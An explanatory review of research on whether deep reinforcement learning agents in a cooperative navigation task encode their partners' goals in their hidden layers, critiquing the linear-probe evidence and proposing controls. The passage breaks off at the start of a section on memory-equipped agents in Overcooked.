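# Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Represent Other Agents' Goals, and Why Do They Fail with Unfamiliar Partners?

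## The navigation task, the training method and the questions asked

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, chooses an action, and then receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. An episode is one run of these steps from a starting situation to a stopping point, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights.

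When several agents learn in the same environment, each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Such agents can learn to divide a task among themselves without exchanging messages, but it is not obvious how. Each network may infer from its observation what the other agents are about to do, or each agent may have settled into a role that happens to fit the roles of its training partners. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) investigated this question experimentally at the University of Tartu in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, and an extended journal version followed under the same title (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2022). Interest in the question comes partly from psychology, where theory of mind means the human ability to infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of others. It also comes from artificial intelligence research on ad hoc teamwork, in which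 agents must collaborate with partners without any chance to coordinate beforehand.

### Three agents and three landmarks

The Tartu group took its task and training method from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017). In the task, called cooperative navigation, three agents move on a plane with three landmarks. They do well when every landmark has an agent on it and no agents collide. An episode lasts 25 steps.

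The code for Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, the maintained version of the task, places agents and landmarks at random in a square two units wide. The agents start at rest. Each is a disc of radius 0.15, so two agents collide when their centres come closer than 0.3, but landmarks don't block movement. An action consists of five numbers, one for a push in each of four directions and a dummy entry for doing nothing. In the original simulator, OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment* (2018), opposite pushes cancel, and an agent loses a quarter of its speed at each step before the new push takes effect. With those settings, an agent that pushes steadily in one direction crosses the square in about 13 steps, so the main difficulty is deciding which agent goes to which landmark rather than getting there in time.

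The reward at each step is

$$r = -\sum_{i=1}^{3} \min_{j} d_{ij} - c.$$

Here $c$ is the number of collisions at that step, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between agent $j$ and landmark $i$. The reward decreases with the sum of the distances from each of the three landmarks to its nearest agent, and decreases further with collisions. Both Tartu papers omit the minus sign in front of the sum. This is almost certainly a typo that was not in the experiments, since Lowe and colleagues describe a reward for proximity, the Farama Foundation code subtracts each minimum distance, and the code released by Matiisen and colleagues runs on this same simulator.

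An example shows why the sign matters. If the landmarks are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and one agent is on each, all three distances are zero and the reward is 0, the highest possible. If instead two agents collide on the first landmark and the third is on the second, the nearest agent to the landmark at (0, 1) is one unit away. The reward is then −1 for distance and −1 for the collision, or −2 in total. The formula as printed would give 0 in both cases, and agents could raise their reward without limit by moving away from the landmarks.

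In the OpenAI code the simulator adds up the rewards of the three agents and gives every agent the total, so no agent can gain at another's expense. Nor does it matter to the reward which agent covers which landmark. There are six ways of assigning three agents to three landmarks, and once the agents are in place all six score the same. (Some are quicker to reach than others from a given start, which is a reason to choose afresh in each episode.)

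Each agent receives its own observation, a list of 14 numbers:

| Places in the list | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | the agent's own velocity |
| 3–4 | the agent's own position |
| 5–6, 7–8, 9–10 | positions of landmarks 1, 2 and 3, relative to the agent |
| 11–12, 13–14 | positions of the two other agents, relative to the agent |

The maintained code returns 18 numbers, but the last four are communication entries, which are always zero because the agents in this task are silent.

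The list always gives the landmarks and the other agents in the same order. Landmark 2 can be anywhere in the square, and its location changes each episode, but its coordinates always occupy places 7 and 8. Only those places distinguish it from landmarks 1 and 3, which look the same and are worth the same. Similarly, agent 2 always comes before agent 3 in agent 1's list. A network can therefore learn a rule such as "go to whatever is in places 7 and 8", and it can come to rely on the habits of whichever partner is in places 11 and 12. These rules would make no sense to someone looking at the plane from above, who would see only dots and crosses, but they are easy to express in the weights of a network that receives a numbered list.

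Matiisen and colleagues describe the task as fully observable, which is true of positions, but an agent's list does not include the other agents' velocities. Their networks also have no memory, so they cannot compare one observation with the previous one. An agent therefore has to judge where a partner is going from everyone's current positions.

### Training with MADDPG

The obvious way to train three agents is to let each one learn by itself and treat the other two as part of the scenery. The trouble is that the scenery keeps changing. While agent 1 learns, agents 2 and 3 are learning as well, so the same action in the same situation has one outcome early in training and another outcome later. Lowe and colleagues start from the observation that this instability disappears once the actions of all the agents are part of the description. Given the state $s$ and the actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$,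 the probability of the next state $s'$ no longer depends on the policies that produced those actions:

$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N).$$

The method, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), uses this fact only during training. Every agent $i$ has two networks. The actor, $\mu_i$, is the policy, which takes the agent's own observation $o_i$ and returns an action $a_i$. The critic, $Q_i$, takes all agents' observations, collected in $\mathbf{x}$, and all their actions, and estimates the total reward still to come. In cooperative navigation with the 14-number list, the critic receives 57 numbers (three observations and three actions), while the actor receives 14.

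During training, each agent repeatedly acts on its own observation, with random noise added to the action so that it tries new things. The program stores the observations, actions, rewards and next observations in a large memory called the replay buffer. From time to time, it draws a random batch of these records and uses them to update each agent's critic and then its actor.

The critic learns by reducing the error

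$$\mathcal{L}(\phi_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N) - y\right)^2\right], \qquad y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(\mathbf{x}', a_1', \dots, a_N').$$

Here $\phi_i$ stands for the critic's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the batch. The target $y$ is the reward agent $i$ received plus the estimated value of the situation that followed, so the critic learns to make its estimate at one step match the reward plus its estimate at the next. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Lowe and colleagues set it to 0.95, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 per cent as much as an immediate one. The primes on $Q_i'$ and the next actions $a_j'$ mark values that come from copies of the networks, which move only a hundredth of the way towards the current networks at each update. This slow change keeps the target from shifting as much with each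 correction to the critic's weights.

The actor's weights $\theta_i$ follow the gradient

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward of agent $i$. It is easiest to read from right to left. The second factor measures how the critic's estimate would change if agent $i$ pushed a little harder in one direction or another, with the other agents' actions held as they were. The first factor measures how each weight of the actor affects that push. Their product gives the direction in which to change the weights so that the action moves towards a higher estimated reward.

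The critics, which receive more information than the actors, are used only during training. Afterwards, each agent's actor chooses actions using only the agent's own 14-number observation. If an actor responds to what a partner is about to do, it must therefore rely on that observation and its trained weights.

Lowe and colleagues found a modest advantage for MADDPG over separate learning in cooperative navigation. With three agents, they report an average distance of 1.767 against 1.858, and 0.209 collisions against 0.375. Matiisen and colleagues at Tartu could not match these figures. They ran a later version of the published code and measured an average distance of 0.221 and 0.500 collisions. They suggest that the original table may have had its two columns switched. A switch would explain the distance but hardly the collisions. They used the current code as their baseline, as the original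 authors advised, so the two sets of absolute numbers are best not compared.

### The actor network and the linear probe

Lowe and colleagues write that their agents learn to infer which landmark they must cover. This describes the agents' behavior on the plane, and the paper includes no analysis of the networks' internals to support it. Such an analysis requires knowing what the actor computes.

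The network is small, with about 19,000 adjustable numbers. Matiisen and colleagues explain the arithmetic in a reply to a reviewer of the journal version. The network multiplies the 14 observed numbers by a 14-by-128 matrix of weights and adds 128 more learned numbers, the biases, to get 128 sums. A rectified linear unit then replaces every negative sum with zero, and the results are the activations of hidden layer 1. Hidden layer 2 repeats the operation on these activations with a 128-by-128 matrix, and an output layer turns its 128 activations into the five numbers of the action. The network carries nothing over from one step to the next.

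A linear probe is a much smaller classifier, which the researcher trains afterwards on recorded activations while the agent's own weights stay frozen. Let $h$ be the 128 activations of one hidden layer, written as a row. The probe computes

$$z = hV + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + e^{z_3}},$$

where $V$ is a 128-by-3 matrix and $b$ a bias of three numbers. The result $z$ holds one score for each landmark, and the second formula, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the probe's answer is then landmark 1. Training sets $V$ and $b$ so that the landmark that the other agent in fact covered gets a high probability. With three landmarks, blind guessing is right a third of the time.

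Everything in the hidden layers comes from the observation, so the layers cannot contain any information about a partner that the 14 numbers lacked. A sufficiently powerful classifier could in principle extract from the observation whatever it could extract from the layers, which is why the probe is restricted to a weighted sum. The network can still rearrange the information. If a weighted sum of activations predicts a partner's landmark well, and a weighted sum of the raw observation does not, then the network has already done some of the computation needed to turn positions into a prediction. The comparison therefore tests how explicit the information is in each place, not how much of it there is. However, a probe can ignore $h$ and still score well by putting its whole answer into the bias $b$ if a partner nearly always ends up at the same landmark.

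The probe predicts an agent's goal, or final landmark, which is the index, from 1 to 3, of the landmark that the agent covers at the last step of the episode. Matiisen and colleagues chose the index over the landmark's coordinates because the coordinates are already in the observation, which they assumed would make them easier to predict. They call the final landmark the agent's intention. One of their reviewers objected that the word means something else in research on multi-agent systems, and they answered by defining an intention as a plan to cover a specific landmark, in line with the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions as concrete plans. I doubt that this answers the objection, because the label records where the agent ended up. An agent that set out for landmark 1, found it taken and turned to landmark 3 is labelled 3 from the first step on, whatever its network was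 computing at the time.

### Information about partners and adaptation to them

The Tartu experiments bear on whether an agent's network contains information about another agent's goal, and on the separate question of whether the agent copes with partners it has never met. The probes predicted the other agent's goal better than chance, but the agents failed badly with scripted partners.

These questions can have different answers. If three agents have learned to go to landmarks 1, 2 and 3 respectively, wherever these lie, they will cover all the landmarks every time, and none of them needs to compute anything about the others. But this arrangement fails when one of them gets a partner that heads for the same landmark. A network could also predict its partner's goal well without using the prediction to choose its action. A probe would then find the prediction, but the agent would still collide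 with its partner.

A co-trained partner is an agent that learned in the same training run as the agent under test, while an unseen partner is one whose policy did not occur in that agent's training. Skill and learning method do not affect this distinction, so an agent that MADDPG produced in a separate run, from different random starting weights, is as much an unseen partner as a hand-written script. Starting each episode from new positions does not give an agent experience with new partners, because in the ordinary form of MADDPG it always trains with the same two agents, in the same two places on the list.

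## Reading other agents' goals from hidden layers

### The probe experiment and its results

Matiisen and colleagues trained three agents for 100,000 episodes, which was about when training converged. They then froze the weights, ran another 4,000 episodes, and recorded each agent's observations, actions, and activations in both hidden layers.

They trained linear probes on these records to predict the agents' final landmarks. Each probe used one kind of input from one agent (the observation, hidden layer 1, hidden layer 2 or the action) to predict the final landmark of either that agent or one of its partners. They trained separate probes for each of the 25 steps, so the probes for the first step learned only from situations in which no agent had moved yet. With three agents to read from, three to predict, four kinds of input and 25 steps, each set of trained agents requires 900 probes.

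Matiisen and colleagues measured each probe's accuracy only on episodes that were not used to train it. In the 2018 preprint, they tested on a random quarter of the episodes. For the journal version, they switched to 4-fold cross-validation. They divided the episodes into four parts, trained on three and tested on the fourth, repeated this until each part had been the test set once, and averaged the results. They also kept only episodes in which each of the other agents covered exactly one landmark at the end, a condition that the preprint does not mention.

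Agents trained with ordinary MADDPG are poor subjects for this test because they develop strong landmark preferences, meaning that they tend to go to the landmark with a particular index wherever it is. In one training run, agent 3 ended up on landmark 3 in 99 per cent of the successful episodes. Always guessing the same landmark predicts such an agent's goal almost perfectly, whatever the activations contain. The main result therefore comes from agents trained with a variant of MADDPG that randomly reorders the agents in each episode. A network then can't rely on the partner in places 11 and 12 having the same habits every time, and landmark preferences become weaker but don't disappear.

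| Input to the probe | Accuracy on another agent's final landmark |
|---|---|
| Observation | close to 33% |
| Hidden layer 1 | 55–80% (journal version), 50–70% (preprint) |
| Hidden layer 2 | lower than from hidden layer 1 |
| Action | close to 33% |

Accuracy was above a third at the first step and rose during the episode. The probes generally predicted an agent's own final landmark better than those of its partners. Matiisen and colleagues expected this, since the same activations guide the agent's movements. The near-chance result from actions is also unsurprising, because an action is a push in some direction, and landmark 2, for example, may lie in any direction. The push alone therefore doesn't reveal even the agent's own landmark index.

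The preprint and the journal version give different ranges for hidden layer 1, although the designs are nearly the same. The authors told a reviewer in the published peer-review record that cross-validation did not change the results and only smoothed the curves. The added condition on episodes is a more likely cause of the difference, but the authors do not discuss it.

Matiisen and colleagues conclude from these numbers that the agents learn to model the intentions of others. The gap between hidden layer 1 and the observation shows that the layer makes the information more explicit. They also describe this change as a learned transformation, but showing that it is learned requires more evidence than a comparison with 33 per cent and with the raw observation.

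The significance tests in the journal version rule out only luck in the draw of episodes. Matiisen and colleagues used a binomial test to compare each accuracy with 33 per cent. The test gives the probability of scoring at least that well by blind guessing. Almost all the results were strongly significant, with exceptions among the predictions from actions. But with 4,000 episodes, even an accuracy of 35 per cent is more than two standard errors above a third. Matiisen and colleagues attribute the small excess over chance in the observation and action probes to remaining landmark preferences.

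### Why a linear probe on the observation fails

The simplest way to predict where a partner is going is to pick the landmark nearest to it. Matiisen and colleagues suggest this may explain the above-chance accuracy at the first step. The observation contains all the information needed to find that landmark, but a linear probe cannot compute which one is nearest because distance is not a linear function of coordinates.

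Let $\ell_k$ be the position of landmark $k$ relative to the observing agent (places 5 to 10 in the list) and $q_j$ the relative position of partner $j$ (places 11 to 14). The vector from partner $j$ to landmark $k$ is $\ell_k - q_j$, and its squared length is

$$\lVert \ell_k - q_j \rVert^2 = \lVert \ell_k \rVert^2 - 2\,\ell_k \cdot q_j + \lVert q_j \rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for all landmarks, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Landmark $k$ is nearer to partner $j$ than landmark $m$ is when

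$$\lVert \ell_k \rVert^2 - \lVert \ell_m \rVert^2 - 2\,(\ell_k - \ell_m)\cdot q_j < 0.$$

Every term on the left is the square of an observed number or the product of two observed numbers. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so it never multiplies two observed numbers together.

For example, suppose the observing agent is at the centre of the square, with partner $j$ and landmark 1 one unit to its right and landmark 2 one unit to its left. Landmark 1 is nearer to the partner. Mirroring the scene puts the partner and landmark 1 on the left and landmark 2 on the right. Landmark 1 is still nearer, but every number in the observation has changed sign. A weighted sum that favoured landmark 1 in the original scene therefore counts against it by the same amount in the mirrored one.

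The argument extends to all layouts at the first step, and it gives an exact answer. Training adjusts the probe's weights $V$ and bias $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct landmark. Suppose the correct landmark is the one nearest to partner $j$, and start with $V$ and $b$ at zero, so that each landmark gets a probability of one third. The gradient for the weights of landmark $k$ is then

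$$\nabla_{V_k} \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, o \left(\tfrac{1}{3} - y_k\right) \right],$$

where $o$ is the observation and $y_k$ is 1 if landmark $k$ is the nearest and 0 if it isn't. Since the simulator places everything at random in a square, each layout is exactly as likely as its mirror image through the centre. The mirror image has the observation $-o$ and the same $y_k$, so the two contributions cancel and the gradient is zero. The gradient for the bias is the average of $\tfrac{1}{3} - y_k$, which is also zero, because each landmark is the nearest one a third of the time. Cross-entropy is a convex function of $V$ and $b$, so a point with zero gradient is a minimum. With unlimited data, the best linear probe on the observation gives every landmark a probability of one third in every situation.

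The real experiment does not match this exactly. Agents don't always end up on the nearest landmark, and a trained policy need not treat a layout and its mirror image alike, so a probe can pick up a little information. Still, the geometry predicts a result "close to 33 per cent", even at the last step, when the partner is standing on its landmark and anyone looking at the plane could name it.

Matiisen and colleagues explain that accuracy from observations does not reach 100 per cent at the end of an episode because a linear probe can't represent the distance function. But this limitation also weakens their main comparison. The observation probe fails because it is linear, and it would fail however obvious the partner's destination was, so almost any layer that transforms its inputs nonlinearly could do better. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions that were in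 a language model's training data, makes the general point that a negative probe result is weak evidence of absence. It shows only that the property is not linearly decodable where the researcher looked.

### What an untrained layer could contribute

The rectified linear units of hidden layer 1 break this cancellation by themselves, before any training. Such a unit can be written as

$$\max(0, x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x + |x|\right),$$

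and $|x|$ has the same value for a layout and for its mirror image. Differences of such absolute values behave much like products. For any two numbers $x$ and $y$,

$$|x + y| - |x - y|$$

is positive when $x$ and $y$ have the same sign and negative when their signs differ, exactly like $xy$. Since $|x|$ is the sum of $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, a weighted sum of four rectified units is enough to compute it, whereas no weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ will do.

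A layer with random weights won't contain neat sets of four like this, but it has 128 units that point in arbitrary directions, and a probe can combine them. There are 105 squares and products of 14 numbers, so 128 units may be enough to expose much of what the nearest-landmark comparison needs. Probing an untrained network would show how much, but neither Tartu paper reports the accuracy of such probes. The preprint compares the probes on actions with probes on random noise, but the noise is unrelated to the observation, so that comparison doesn't address the question.

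A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, ran this control on a learned policy that builds molecules step by step and is rewarded for drug-likeness. Linear probes predicted properties such as size and polarity very accurately from its activations, but probes on a network with the same architecture and random weights predicted every one of these properties essentially as accurately. For drug-likeness, the two scores were within 0.005 of each other. The information came from how the network receives atoms and bonds and had little to do with the reward.

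*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a formal test. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a brain scan found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In one experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 copies of the network with random weights. When the probes classified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable from those of the random networks.

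The test is easy to transfer to the navigation task. A researcher would take the observations from the 4,000 recorded episodes, feed them into $B$ networks with the Tartu architecture and fresh random weights, and train the same probes on their hidden layers. The untrained networks would never control an agent, so the episodes and the final landmarks would stay as they are. If $T$ is the accuracy from the trained network and $T_b$ the accuracy from random network $b$, the p-value is

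$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. The size of the gap would matter more, because it measures how much training contributed.

The same control, probing untrained networks, would help explain the drop from hidden layer 1 to hidden layer 2. Matiisen and colleagues presume that layer 2 concentrates on choosing an action and loses some information about partners. That may be right, but random layers can lose information too. In another experiment from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes predicted the geographical coordinates of places from their names. The share of variance they explained fell from about 0.45 at the input of a language model to about 0.38 after the input had passed through random layers. If untrained navigation networks showed a similar drop, there would be no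 need to attribute it to layer 2 concentrating on actions.

### How much an agent's own landmark gives away

Random guessing is right a third of the time, but a probe on a hidden layer can use the layer's information about the agent's own destination. That information is relevant because the three agents' destinations depend on one another. The following arithmetic does not appear in either Tartu paper.

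Suppose the three agents end up on three different landmarks, and agent 1 ends up on landmark 2. Agent 3 must then be on landmark 1 or 3, and without further information, a guess between the two is right half the time. So a layer that contained only the agent's own target would allow 50 per cent accuracy in guessing each partner's landmark.

A linear probe can make this inference easily. If the scores $z_1, z_2, z_3$ identify the agent's own landmark, a probe for a partner can use $-z_1, -z_2, -z_3$, which puts the agent's own landmark last. The result is weaker if the probe reads the agent's own landmark imperfectly. Let $a$ be the accuracy of that reading, and suppose the errors favour no landmark in particular. When the reading is right, the guess about the partner is right half the time. When it is wrong, the probe excludes a landmark where the partner might well be and keeps one where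 it can't be, and the guess is right only a quarter of the time. The expected accuracy is therefore

$$\frac{a}{2} + \frac{1 - a}{4} = \frac{1 + a}{4}.$$

This gives 50 per cent when the reading is perfect, 45 per cent when $a$ is 0.8, and a third when the reading is a blind guess.

The low end of the journal version's range, 55 per cent, is 22 points above blind guessing but only 5 points above exclusion. The low end of the preprint's range equals the exclusion baseline of 50 per cent. Exclusion alone cannot produce the high end, 80 per cent, unless the partners have strong preferences.

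The exact bar for the Tartu data is unknown. Matiisen and colleagues selected episodes in which each of the other agents covered one landmark, but two agents can cover the same one. If two agents end up on different landmarks in a share $d$ of the selected episodes, knowing the observing agent's landmark perfectly gives an accuracy of $d/2$ on the other agent's, or 45 per cent when $d$ is 0.9. Any preference between the remaining landmarks raises the bar again. If agent 3 chooses landmark 1 over landmark 3 in 60 per cent of the episodes that agent 1 finishes on landmark 2, a probe that has learned this will be right 60 per cent of the time in those episodes. A researcher with the recorded episodes could calculate the bar from a three-by-three table counting the partner's final landmark for each final landmark of the observing agent.

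### What one snapshot can reveal

The agents have no memory and do not observe their partners' velocities, so they cannot distinguish a partner crossing landmark 1 at full speed on its way to landmark 3 from one resting on landmark 1.

At the first step all positions are random, so the layout is the only clue. The nearest-landmark rule can be quite accurate here, but its accuracy has a limit that we can calculate (the Tartu papers don't make this calculation either). Three landmarks divide the square into three regions, each containing the points closest to one landmark. If the regions have shares $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ of the area, three randomly placed agents have three different nearest landmarks with probability $6A_1A_2A_3$. This probability is highest when the regions are equal, at 6/27, or 22 per cent. In at least 78 per cent of starting layouts, then, two or more agents have the same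 nearest landmark, and at least one of them has to go elsewhere if they are to cover all three.

The expected number of different nearest landmarks is at most $3\,(1 - (2/3)^3)$, or about 2.1. If the three agents always ended up on different landmarks, then on average at most 2.1 of them could end up on the landmark that was nearest to them at the start. The nearest-landmark rule would then be right up to 70 per cent of the time at the first step. The figure could be higher in the successful episodes alone, if layouts without conflicts are easier to solve. The accuracies reported for hidden layer 1 rise over the episode, so the values near 55 per cent presumably come from its early part. A layer that encoded only rough nearness could produce them.

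The partners' positions carry more information later in the episode, because the partners have been moving. By the last step, a partner on a landmark is at distance zero from it, so the nearest-landmark rule is always right. We would therefore expect accuracy to rise in a layer that represents where the partners are, so the rise isn't evidence that the network has become better at predicting what they will do.

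Matiisen and colleagues suggest that accuracy stays well below 100 per cent even then because an agent doesn't need to know which partner goes to which landmark, only whether its own landmark will be free. This is plausible, but it narrows the claim. An agent that knows its landmark will be free can infer that both partners will be elsewhere, which leaves two possible landmarks for each and brings accuracy back to the 50 per cent of the exclusion argument. If this explanation is right, the natural target for a probe is whether another agent will be on the landmark the observing agent is heading for. Matiisen and colleagues did not train such a probe.

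Layouts in which two agents have the same nearest landmark would be a harder test of prediction. The nearest-landmark rule predicts the same destination for both agents, so it must be wrong about at least one if they end up at different landmarks. If a probe on the first step can predict which agent will give way, the layer contains information about how the agents settle the conflict. A researcher can pick out these layouts from the starting positions alone.

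In the preprint, Matiisen and colleagues grant that one could call their result "a far cry" from reading the intentions of others, but defend it as a necessary building block for reading more complex intentions. In the journal version, they call the agents' intention reading rather simplistic because it uses a single observation, and add that more complex scenarios might require networks with memory.

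### The dispute over the word "intention"

The journal reviewer who objected to the word "intention" also questioned the result. In the first round of the exchange, the authors wrote that many people believed neural networks could represent other agents' intentions, but that to their knowledge nobody before them had shown it empirically.

In the second round, the reviewer said it was a very big claim that hidden layers provide clear information about other agents' intentions, and asked for cross-validation, a statistical analysis or at least tests in more complex scenarios. The reviewer added that the manuscript described landmarks, or goals in reinforcement learning terms, rather than intentions, and suggested different wording.

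The authors added the cross-validation and the binomial test but did not change the task. They defended the word "intentions" with Bratman's distinction between desires, which represent goals, and intentions, which are plans. Accordingly, they changed the abstract's explanation of intentions from "specific aims or goals" in 2018 to "specific aims or plans" in 2022.

Bratman's account of intention fits the Tartu networks less well than it may seem. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which Matiisen and colleagues cite, an intention is a commitment that a person does not reconsider at every moment and treats as fixed when planning other things. These networks cannot store a commitment from one step to the next, because they compute each action from the current observation alone. Their behaviour can still look committed, because an agent that moves towards a landmark gets closer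 to it, which makes the same calculation more likely to favour that landmark at the next step. Whether this pattern counts as a plan is debatable. It depends on both the network and the changing positions, so it isn't captured by the final landmark, which is all the probes had to predict.

An experiment could help settle the dispute. The probes read an agent's own final landmark from its own hidden layers comparatively well, so they also provide an estimate, at each step, of where the agent's network is currently steering it. In some episodes this estimate will change halfway, for instance when an agent finds its landmark taken. A researcher could check in these episodes whether the observing agent's hidden layer matches the partner's current target or its eventual one. A match with the current target, before the partner's position reveals it, would be a decent reason to speak of intentions.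 Otherwise "predicted final position" describes the finding just as well, with fewer assumptions.

The other reviewer asked how a learning system could tell a real intention from a faked one. Matiisen and colleagues replied that agents in a cooperative task have no incentive to deceive one another, and left the question for future work. It still matters because in cooperative navigation a partner's position and its plan nearly always indicate the same landmark, so the probes cannot separate them. If an opponent feinted, its position and plan would indicate different landmarks.

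### Controls that would settle the point

Probing became popular in research on language, where it also drew criticism. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's good score reflects the network or only the probe's capacity to learn. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

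A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random tags. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but let the probe memorise nearly all the random tags. This supports using linear probes, as Matiisen and colleagues did.

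We would learn little about the Tartu result from the control task, however, because the task depends on items that recur, as words do, and positions on a plane practically never recur. A probe that has memorised random labels for the training episodes can't apply them to the test episodes, so it will fall back to chance. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, notes that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to anything broader than properties of single words. Even for language, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as rather trivial problems that a pure memoriser solves best and that don't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes received the activations of a random model, which means that the control measures the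 activations as well as the probe.

Shuffling the labels completely is no more informative. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes trained on shuffled labels scored almost exactly the baseline given by label frequencies at each position, for example 0.498 to 0.502 against a baseline of 0.500. In the Tartu data, such a control would score roughly the frequency of each partner's favourite landmark. A S and colleagues included a random-label control in their study of the molecule-building policy, but the comparison with the untrained network exposed the problem.

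A restricted shuffle is much more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where a probe could predict success merely by inferring a hidden state's position, because some positions have higher success rates than others. The control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any link between the labels and individual questions. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

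The equivalent for cooperative navigation would be to shuffle a partner's final landmark among episodes that share the observing agent's final landmark. A probe trained on these labels could still use exclusion and the partner's preferences, but not the partner's position in a particular episode. Subtracting its accuracy from that of a probe trained on the real labels would show how much the layer contains about the partner beyond what the agent's own target reveals.

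*Conditional probing* (2021) reaches the same end by another route. It compares a probe that receives only some baseline information $B$ with a probe that receives $B$ and the activations $h$, and measures how much the activations reduce the uncertainty about the target $Y$:

$$H(Y \mid B) - H(Y \mid B, h).$$

Here $H$ is the lowest cross-entropy that a probe of the chosen kind can achieve. If $B$ is the agent's own final landmark and the agents end up on three different landmarks, $B$ leaves two equally likely landmarks for another agent. The baseline probe's uncertainty is then 1 bit, compared with 1.58 bits for a blind guess among three. Only a reduction below 1 bit would be credited to the activations.

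It would also help to know how accurately a partner's final landmark can be predicted from a single observation. Belinkov calls such an upper bound a skyline, and one way to estimate it is to train a separate model directly on the input. For the navigation task, a small non-linear network could predict the landmark from the 14 numbers the agent receives at each step. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses a non-linear probe with layers of 128 and 64 units alongside its linear ones, and that size would be suitable here. If the skyline at the first step were 60 per cent, an accuracy of 55 per cent from hidden layer 1 would mean that the layer exposes most of the available information about the landmark. If the skyline were 90 per cent, the same accuracy would mean that most of that information remains implicit or has been lost.

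Belinkov also describes a control that changes the training itself. He, Ravichander and Hovy trained networks on data where a linguistic property was useless for the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict the property. In the navigation task, one could train an agent to reach a landmark while two other agents, whose positions don't affect its reward, move around. If probes predict these agents' destinations from hidden layer 1 about as well as Matiisen and colleagues predicted those of real partners, the information there does not come from the need to coordinate. Probing the network at several points during training would be an easier check of the same kind. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for an agent that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

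Both the untrained-network control and the restricted shuffle need only the recorded episodes, and together they would largely settle whether training makes the partners' destinations more explicit, as Matiisen and colleagues claim. It does if trained networks clearly beat random ones and keep a good part of their advantage when a probe already has the agent's own landmark. If random networks do about as well, hidden layer 1 is doing what any rectified layer does to a list of positions. Perhaps the most likely result is in between, with the architecture partly exposing nearness and training sharpening it. Even a clear win for the trained networks would not show whether the agents use the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, recommends a causal test for checking this, in which the researcher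 shifts the activations along the direction that a probe has found and watches whether the behaviour changes.

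## Agents with memory and the conditions under which they encode their partners

The Tartu agents computed every action from a single snapshot, which cannot show some facts about a partner. For example, a fast cook and a slow cook standing at the same counter look identical in a snapshot and can be distinguished only by their behaviour over time. An agent needs memory to infer such a fact, and doing so helps only if the agent meets partners who differ.

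In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with memory alongside many different partners. They wanted to know whether, and under which conditions, rewarding agents only for the task leads their networks to encode how skilled a partner is.

### A kitchen with fast and slow partners

The agents play Overcooked-AI, a research version of a cooperative cooking game. Two agents share a kitchen of at most five by five tiles and earn a joint reward for every soup they deliver. The two subtasks are putting ingredients into the pot and serving, which means fetching a bowl, filling it and delivering the soup.

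Only one of the two agents learns. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained two networks for its partner beforehand, one for each subtask, and these stay fixed. They vary the partner's skill by giving it a cooldown for each subtask, which is the number of time steps that must pass between its actions. A partner with cooldowns (1, 9) is quick with ingredients and slow at serving. The learning agent has a cooldown of 2 for everything, and one of its actions sets the subtask that the partner works on.

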